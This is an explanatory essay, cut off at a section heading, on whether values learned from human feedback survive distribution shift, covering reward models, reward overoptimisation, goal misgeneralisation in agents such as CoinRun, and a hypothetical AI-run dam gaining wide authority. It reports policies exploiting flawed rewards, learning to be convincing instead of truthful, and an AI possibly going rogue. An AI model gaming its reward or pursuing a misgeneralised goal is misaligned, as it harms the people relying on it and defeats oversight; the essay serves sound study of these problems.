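# Whether values learned from human feedback survive distribution shift, and whether simple targets such as conservation survive it better

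## Value targets, human feedback and distribution shift

AI developers rarely specify in full what they want a system to do. Instead, they collect people's judgements of its behaviour and train it on those judgements. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes back to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train robotic agents and Atari players. OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised the method for large language models in 2022, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the same basic steps.

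The human judgements used in feedback training come from a narrow range of situations. Typically, a rater reads two answers on a screen from a system that could only produce text. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, don't yet know how well the resulting values hold up once the situations change, training continues, or the system can do much more than produce text. One proposal is to train for a simple target, such as conserving what already exists, in the hope that it will survive such changes better than the full range of human values. Whether that would help depends partly on what feedback training produces and on what "survive" means.

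### From comparisons to a policy

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people, which gets it to follow instructions. This method is limited because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Their running example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The record of the judgement contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference.

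From many such records developers fit a *learned reward*, also called a reward model: a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a number to response $y$ given prompt $x$. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final output layer with one that outputs a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

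$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and about 95% when $y_1$ scores 3 points higher. Fitting the reward means choosing $r$ to maximise the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other response.

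The formula uses only the differences between scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The scores therefore have no absolute zero, and a win over a terrible alternative can be recorded in the same way as a win over a good one. Comparisons also do not establish why a response won. Zhao gives the example of a medical question on which the rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice does not determine how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would rank two longer answers. Raters also differ, and a single scoring function cannot always summarise their preferences faithfully. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) starts from this limitation.

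The last step trains the *policy*, the system's way of choosing actions. For a language model this is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. Developers adjust it to score well on the learned reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from which this step began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

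Here $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p$ is the new policy's distribution over responses to a given prompt, and $q$ is the reference policy's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If the new policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

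For a fixed prompt the objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in their scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148. This is why errors that look minor when developers fit the reward can grow in the next step, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes.

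The penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not from what people want. If the starting policy already made a harmful response likely, staying close to it offers no protection. The penalty is also averaged over training prompts, so the objective does not directly constrain what the policy does with other prompts.

Many current pipelines estimate the value of a response from a group of sampled responses instead of training a separate network, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes. Some developers have another AI model make the comparisons, or use rewards that a program can verify. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. DPO still learns a reward implicitly, because solving the equation above for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

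### What "the learned values" refers to

When people ask whether a system's learned values survived some change, they may mean the *value target* (what the trainers intend the system to promote or respect), the learned reward (a function that somebody can inspect and test), or whatever the policy in fact pursues when it acts. The learned reward can differ from the value target, and the policy can pursue something other than the learned reward.

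A learned reward can differ from the intended target. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot whose user demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. The user wants to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage, but the reward "avoid laptops" fits the demonstrations equally well. Raters' mistakes can cause the same problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that if supervisors reward answers because of false beliefs, a policy may learn to be as convincing as possible, which would earn more reward than telling the truth.

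The other gap is between the reward and the policy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is correctly set at 1 for reaching a door. But during training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so high reward is not evidence of which one the agent has learned. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it as a fundamental problem with the method that a policy can perform poorly in deployment even if every reward in training was correct.

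Hubinger and colleagues call closing the first gap *outer alignment* and closing the second *inner alignment*. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly distinguished between ideal, design and revealed specifications, which Analytics India Magazine describes as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour.

A policy can be said to pursue a goal without containing one. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term *optimiser* for a system that internally searches through options and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search. A trained network may also lack an internal objective, yet bring about some outcomes so regularly that describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour well. This behavioural sense of "pursues" is enough for most of the experiments on goals and distribution shift. Whether or not the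 finished policy contains a goal, it does not use the learned reward when it acts. The reward matters again only if developers resume training or use it to choose among the policy's outputs.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which people gave their feedback and those in which the system acts. For a system that predicts labels, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as

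$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)$$

with $x$ the input and $y$ the correct label. In the case of values, $x$ is a situation and $y$ the judgement people would make of it. The situations can change while people would still judge each one as before. That is *covariate shift*, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Alternatively the situations look the same and the right judgement of them has changed, which Zhao calls *concept shift*. Familiar-looking inputs are no guarantee that the old answers still apply.

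The mildest shift is to new inputs of a familiar kind. Feedback collection could have included them, and may have included similar ones, but they appear more often or in new combinations in deployment. More data of the same kind usually helps. Even so, a policy can do well on average and fail in rare cases that matter a great deal, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that no general rule connects the size of a shift to its danger.

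Inputs that had no chance of appearing in training raise a harder problem. Zhao considers a set of situations $A$ that has probability zero in training but positive probability in deployment, and two rules for the right answer that agree everywhere outside $A$ and give opposite answers inside it. Both rules generate the same training data, however much feedback is collected from the training distribution, so a learner that sees only those data learns the same policy in both cases. Inside $A$, that policy must be wrong under at least one of the rules.

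The proof shows only that the data cannot determine whether the policy will fail. The outcome depends on the learning method's assumptions, which can be good. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks with three and five tines that then encounters one with four. Such a fork had zero probability in training, but training examples lie on either side of it, and a network that has learned what makes something a fork will recognise it. A fork with two or six tines lies outside the range of the examples. Some regions also have no training examples because collecting them would cost too much or put people in danger.

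A *power shift*, as it may be called, also stands out for its danger. The system gains options, resources or authority that it lacked in training. Its inputs may look the same, but the available actions and their consequences have changed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the extreme case of "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot directly test whether a system would decline such an option without exposing themselves to the risk, so they have to infer the answer from safe inputs. Carlsmith does not think such inferences are hopeless in general. He remarks that he can be quite confident his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had it. Most power shifts are less dramatic than this, but new authority generally creates situations for which nobody has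 yet collected feedback.

### Robustness and persistence

Values are *robust*, in the sense that matters for safety, if the system keeps to the intended target under a stated shift. Zhao's worst-case definition of risk outside the training distribution supplies a way to write this down. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments somebody cares about, and let $R_e(\pi)$ be how badly policy $\pi$ does in environment $e$, judged by the value target. The policy is robust over $\mathcal{E}$, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

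$$\sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(\pi) \leq \varepsilon$$

A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. No policy can meet the condition if $\mathcal{E}$ includes every conceivable environment, and the condition is of little interest if $\mathcal{E}$ includes only the training environments.

Persistence is a weaker property. A value persists if the system acts on it both before and after the shift, whether or not it was the right value. In a building with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the maze agent would keep its objective but fail at the task if it skilfully made its way to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to follow its own objective under a shift more reliably than the one used in training, since it computes its behaviour from its own.

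A system that fails in new conditions may still have the intended objective but lack the skill to achieve it. If the target refers to people's wishes, it may require different conduct when those wishes change, and a system that carries on exactly as before is then not robust. Evidence that a simple value persists counts in its favour only if training instilled the intended value in the first place and people would still endorse the target in the new situation.

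### The dam and the valley

In a hypothetical example, an AI system operates a dam at the head of a river valley and can raise or lower the flow by at most 5% a day. To train it, engineers show people pairs of forecasts for the coming month that differ only in the schedule of water releases, and ask which they prefer. The engineers fit a reward model to the answers and train a policy on it, with a penalty for departing from the schedules that the dam's human operators used to follow.

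The engineers build two versions. In the conservation version, the target is to keep every native species in the valley at its present numbers, and ecologists compare the forecasts by that standard. This target can be stated briefly in English, at least to a reader who already has the list of species and the latest census. In the reflective version, the target is to manage the valley as its residents would want on reflection, and the residents compare the forecasts. Nobody could write that target out in full, because it covers livelihoods, flood risk, the look of the river, fairness between upstream and downstream farms, and presumably the wildlife.

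The two groups of raters mostly agree when changes are this small. Neither group likes a sudden release that washes fish eggs out of the gravel, because it also floods pasture. The two learned rewards may therefore rank almost all the training forecasts the same way. A policy that only keeps the water level at the town bridge within its usual range might score well on both, much as preferring red objects worked for the maze agent.

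A slightly drier April than any on record would be a new input of a familiar kind. A fish disease that no forecast had included would be an input that could not have appeared in training. A power shift would occur if, after some good years, the regional government put the system in charge of the whole river basin, giving it control of every dam, the pumping stations, the farms' water allocations and a budget for buying land. The system could then dry out one district to keep fish numbers steady in another, or move an entire village off the flood plain, and raters never compared forecasts in which such things happened.

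The new authority also leaves the targets incompletely defined. "Every native species" might still mean those native to the valley, or now those native to the basin, where some species are native to one tributary and invasive in the next. The residents whose reflection is supposed to count now include many people who never rated a forecast, and some of them want the water the valley has been using.

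## How accurate a learned reward stays outside its training data

The dam engineers' data could fit two different rewards equally well, one that depends on the fish and one that depends on the water level at the bridge. Researchers have used mathematics and measurements to partly answer how badly a learned reward can go wrong in new conditions.

### Rewards that the data cannot separate

Suppose two numbers sum up each forecast: $a$ measures how far the river strays from its usual level at the bridge, and $b$ measures the loss of fish eggs. The engineers fit a linear reward:

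$$r = -(w_a\, a + w_b\, b)$$

In the training forecasts, only sudden releases destroy eggs, and they also move the water level. With suitable units, the change in water level $a$ always equals the loss of eggs $b$. The reward then reduces to $-(w_a + w_b)\,a$, so the comparisons can determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 1, the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$ fit equally well, even though the last pair rewards the loss of eggs. If a disease then kills the eggs without moving the water level, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the three rewards give this outcome scores of 0, −1 and +2.

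Nonlinear rewards have this problem too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls these functions the *feasible set*. The function that the fitting procedure returns from this set depends on the learning method's assumptions, including whatever the underlying language model has already learned about rivers and fish.

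Often this does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application, in which case it doesn't matter which one is right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a positive result from earlier work by Skalse. If raters see everything that happens, choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and compare all possible courses of events, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of each course up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy.

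These conditions are hard to meet. The dam's raters compared only small changes, and even their consistency could be a drawback. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments, choices without any noise never contain enough information to recover the optimal policies. If someone always prefers a normal month to a flood, and a slightly better month to a normal one, their choices rank the three outcomes but don't show how large a risk of flooding the slightly better month would justify. Noisy choices carry some of that information, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference between outcomes is large. A simple target might need fewer comparisons to identify, which is a separate argument, but those comparisons would still have to distinguish it from the other candidates.

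### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on comparisons held out of training, but they ultimately care about *regret*, the gap in true value between the best policy available and the one they get. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret.

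A simple example with the dam shows why. Suppose true values range from 0 to 1, and 999 of every 1,000 schedules in the training data are ordinary ones worth 0.5, which the reward model scores correctly. The other schedule cuts the flow by the full 5% every day, leaving about a fifth of the river after a month. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The average error is only 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random pairs would include the bad schedule about twice. But a policy that maximises the learned reward chooses that schedule every time, and its regret is 0.5, the largest possible in this example. If the bad schedule were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.5.

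A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With a gap of 0.5 between the two scores, a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ chooses the bad schedule 13% of the time, while one trained at $\beta = 0.05$ chooses it 96% of the time.

A guarantee exists when the training data cover every option. If each option has a probability of at least $p$ in training and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then the error on any single option is at most $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret of the reward-maximising policy is at most $2\varepsilon/p$. In the dam example this bound equals 2, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the engineers would need an average error below 0.00005. A language model can produce so many texts that $p$ is too close to zero for any achievable error to give a useful guarantee.

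This section concerns policies that maximise the learned reward. If a policy pursues a different goal even though the reward is correct, as the maze agent might, a more accurate reward model would not reveal the mismatch.

### Choosing the best-scoring option

The damage from an imperfect score also depends on how strongly a system selects for high scores. The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy produces $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error.

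Let $V$ and $X$ be independent standard normal variables, so that the error varies exactly as much as the value. For the normal case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of an option with a known score. With both averages at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}\; u = \frac{u}{2}$$

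On average, therefore, half of a high score is true value and the rest is luck. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 10,000 options, these averages rise to 5.45 and 2.72. Adding options makes the top score overstate the true value by more, but the option chosen is still better on average.

The next example changes only the error. It is zero for 999 options in 1,000, so the score is exactly right for them. For the remaining one, the error is at least 100 and has a long tail. A quarter of these errors exceed 200, and one in a hundred exceeds 1,000.

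| Number of options | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.01 |

With 10 options, there is a 99% chance that none has a large error, and the nearly perfect score picks better options than the noisy one. With 10,000 options, about ten have a large error. The option with the largest error gets the highest score, and because the size of the error is unrelated to the option's value, that option is on average no better than one picked at random. Anyone who had tested both scores with 10 or 100 options would have preferred the nearly perfect one.

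The second kind of error is *heavy-tailed*. Formally, $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$, so that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can't be relied on against such errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Take a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that, in a fraction $c/t$ of cases, it gives a response whose error exceeds $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, and costs a KL divergence of roughly

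$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}$$

which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. With the errors in the table, $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the policy changes one response in a thousand. Its average score rises by more than 10, its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.008, and its true value hardly changes. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the divergence is about 0.0001. The theorem covers language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

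Kwa and colleagues also prove that if value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. This result can fail if the error depends on the value. In one of their examples, the true value is standard normal, and the error is zero except for mediocre options, those with a value between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is neither heavy-tailed nor biased, yet nearly all the options that score above a very high threshold are mediocre, because an error with variance 4 is more likely to produce an extreme score than a true value with variance 1.

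Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's distribution on random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence to more than 13. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Other reward sources may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, and capping a trading system's reward would make it indifferent to very large losses.

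### What researchers have measured since 2022

Gao and colleagues had already shown that true quality can fall as selection on a learned reward gets stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then selected for high scores from each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As selection got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

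With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

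Larger proxies and more data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the selection but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Collecting fresh labels during training looked more promising in theory. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by $\gamma d \log k$.

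Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. Stronger selection produces responses less like those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it stops helping. The policies they tested were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can. Because the experiment uses the gold model in place of people, it doesn't measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

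*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of gold scores. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used each of three reward models to select from up to 405 responses, then scored the selections with a separate "gold" reward model. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but its selections received the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025), which adapts training to the difficulty of each comparison, reports that gold scores kept rising on 300 prompts from outside the training distribution. Both papers were testing their own remedies, and both used another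 reward model as the judge.

Many current reward models are generative, meaning they write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy against such models in five sizes. It explicitly does not claim that results improve steadily during training or with every increase in size.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners that exploit rewards learned from preferences, lists ensembles of reward models, averaging of their weights, and constraints as ways to mitigate the problem. It also notes that a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence gives guarantees that the KL penalty cannot. This divergence sums $(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}})^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all responses, so it becomes large when a policy makes a very rare response merely uncommon. The policy above that changed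 one response in a thousand had a KL divergence of 0.008, but its $\chi^2$ divergence is about 10 and stays there as $t$ grows.

### Moving a reward model to another dataset

Overoptimisation causes distribution shift, but a reward model can also meet new prompts and responses when nothing is being optimised against it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this second case using a supervisor less capable than the system it supervised. They used three public datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small model on half of the training data, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then tested the larger model on the other datasets in the same category, without further training.

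Their results for Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset illustrate the pattern. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which a model preferred the right response, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model and source of its training labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter teacher, dataset's own labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| 8-billion-parameter student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
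| The same student with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The student model beat its teacher on data similar to its training data, but it did only slightly better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The comparisons in Anthropic Helpful were learnable, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on them reached 72.6% accuracy.

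The remedy, *representation anchoring*, rests on the idea that the pretrained model already contains widely useful features for judging responses, and that training on one narrow dataset distorts them. Le and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \big\rVert^2$$

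Here $h_t$ is the vector of $k$ internal activations in the last layer at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and the full loss sums the penalty over both responses in a pair. The weakest of the three penalties tested, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, worked best, and stronger ones interfered with learning the task. Stopping training early recovered less than half as much accuracy on Anthropic Helpful as the penalty did.

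Anchoring had the best result or tied for it in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but when a Qwen model moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 2.6 points below its teacher.

Anchoring also left most of the accuracy gap in place. On unfamiliar datasets, students with ordinary training were on average 6.37 points less accurate than models trained directly on those datasets. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of those points to the change of dataset, since that gap remains even when the student learns from correct labels, and the other 1.15 to the weak teacher. Anchoring cut the weak teacher's share to 0.23 points, so students were nearly as accurate as if they had learned from correct labels on the original dataset.

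Some of the 5.22 points may not be errors. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, while the other two helpfulness datasets rely on human raters who were given different instructions. A model that learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly would still rank some responses differently from raters who apply another standard. The experiment mixes covariate shift with concept shift, and Le and colleagues say they cannot separate the causes.

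Distribution shift can also make the supervisor less accurate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a weak image classifier labelled pictures with kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, that were absent from its training data. For 11 of 19 kinds, the strong model trained on these labels was less accurate than the weak one. The paper's remedy trains the strong model on labels from several weak models and learns how much weight to give each. In one alignment test, weak models trained on comparisons about helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. Across their alignment tests, Jeon and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the best competing method. The image result suggests that collecting new labels in the new situation, the obvious fix for a shift, may make a system worse if the raters are new to that situation too.

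### Recognising what a particular user wants

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow a preference that changes from one user to the next. Its benchmark has 1,097 items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four answers to the same request, written in styles that differ, for instance, in how formal, technical or long they are. Each answer also has its own prompt, written so that this answer fits it best. For example, the terse, formal answer best fits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and the casual one best fits a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers.

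The best of 24 reward models and scoring set-ups picked the right answer out of four in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It was a general language model with 235 billion parameters that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the answers. A dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 49.16%, and was right in 69.97% of comparisons between two answers, where guessing gives 50%.

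The dedicated model and the large language model differed far more in stability. Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The dedicated model ranked all four answers the same way for all three wordings in 58% of cases, and the large language model did so in only 16%. A score that changes with the wording is a poor basis for selection, even if it is right about half the time. With the same underlying Llama model, DPO's implicit reward found the right answer in 31% of cases, compared with 39% for an explicitly trained reward model.

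The benchmark is artificial, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and it covers only style. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether higher scores on it lead to better policies. Still, the task is easier in one respect than learning a person's values, because the prompt indicates what the user wants.

### Why these are mild shifts

All the shifts in these experiments on language models are mild compared with a power shift. A new style of answer, a longer prompt or another team of raters changes what the reward model reads, but the system can still only write text, and someone can check that text before anything depends on it. Most of the shifts are new inputs of a familiar kind. Overoptimisation is more serious, because selection favours the responses that the reward model overrates. It most resembles a power shift in that the policy chooses from a larger set of options.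 But best-of-n sampling draws those options from the same policy as before, whereas new authority adds options that the old policy could never have produced.

Errors can also grow with the size of the actions. Suppose the dam's reward model misjudges the harm of a change in flow by 0.01 for each percentage point. If the system can change the flow by at most 5% in a day, the daily error is at most 0.05, and the engineers would probably never notice it. If the system can stop the river altogether, the error can reach 1, as large as the whole range of values in the earlier example. If the mistake makes large changes look better than they are, a policy that maximises the score will favour them.

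## Systems that keep their skills and pursue a different goal

Even if the dam's engineers had specified the reward correctly, training could still have produced the policy that only keeps the water at the bridge near its usual level. If a disease then reached the river, that policy would keep holding the level skilfully while the fish eggs died. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

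*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, a model is capable of the task its designers intended but does some other task well instead.

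The capability condition excludes failures that come from incompetence alone. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of a landscape upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and was not pursuing any goal.

Skilled but unwanted behaviour can come from a wrong reward as well as from goal misgeneralisation. One can tell them apart by scoring the behaviour in the new situation with the reward from training. A policy that exploits a wrong reward scores well on it, whereas a misgeneralised policy scores badly (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

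This check can be hard to apply when the reward comes from people. InstructGPT gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether the reward was at fault. Its training may have included few harmful requests, in which case "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" would have earned the same reward. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make the reward itself the problem.

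Drift differs from both because the values change over time, through further training or accumulated context. In goal misgeneralisation, nothing inside the system has to change. The dam's policy was holding the water level all along and the disease only revealed this, so its goal persisted but was not robust.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration, from 2022, uses a small network that plays the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels generated by a program, so memorising a route was useless. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. In every training level, the coin was next to a wall at the far right.

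The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right.

The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them in the rest of the level too. Their original agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the misplaced coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them.

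The 2% figure is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they widened the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

### Correct feedback that the agent could see

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that, unlike the one in CoinRun, had a way to find out during the test that it was doing badly. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained points for each correct sphere, lost points for each wrong one, and received its past reward as part of its input. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had left.

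For the test, they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, losing points, and did far worse than a random policy. Training had never rewarded it for following anyone, although one side task was to predict its partner's position. Other researchers had built the agent to study learning by imitation, so this failure was not set up on purpose, unlike most known examples. Shah and colleagues caution that deliberately designed examples are little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

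Another of their examples is closer to conservation. An agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees and earned next to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every one. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent's growing skill had created a situation that its earlier experience didn't cover.

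### What decides which goal a system learns

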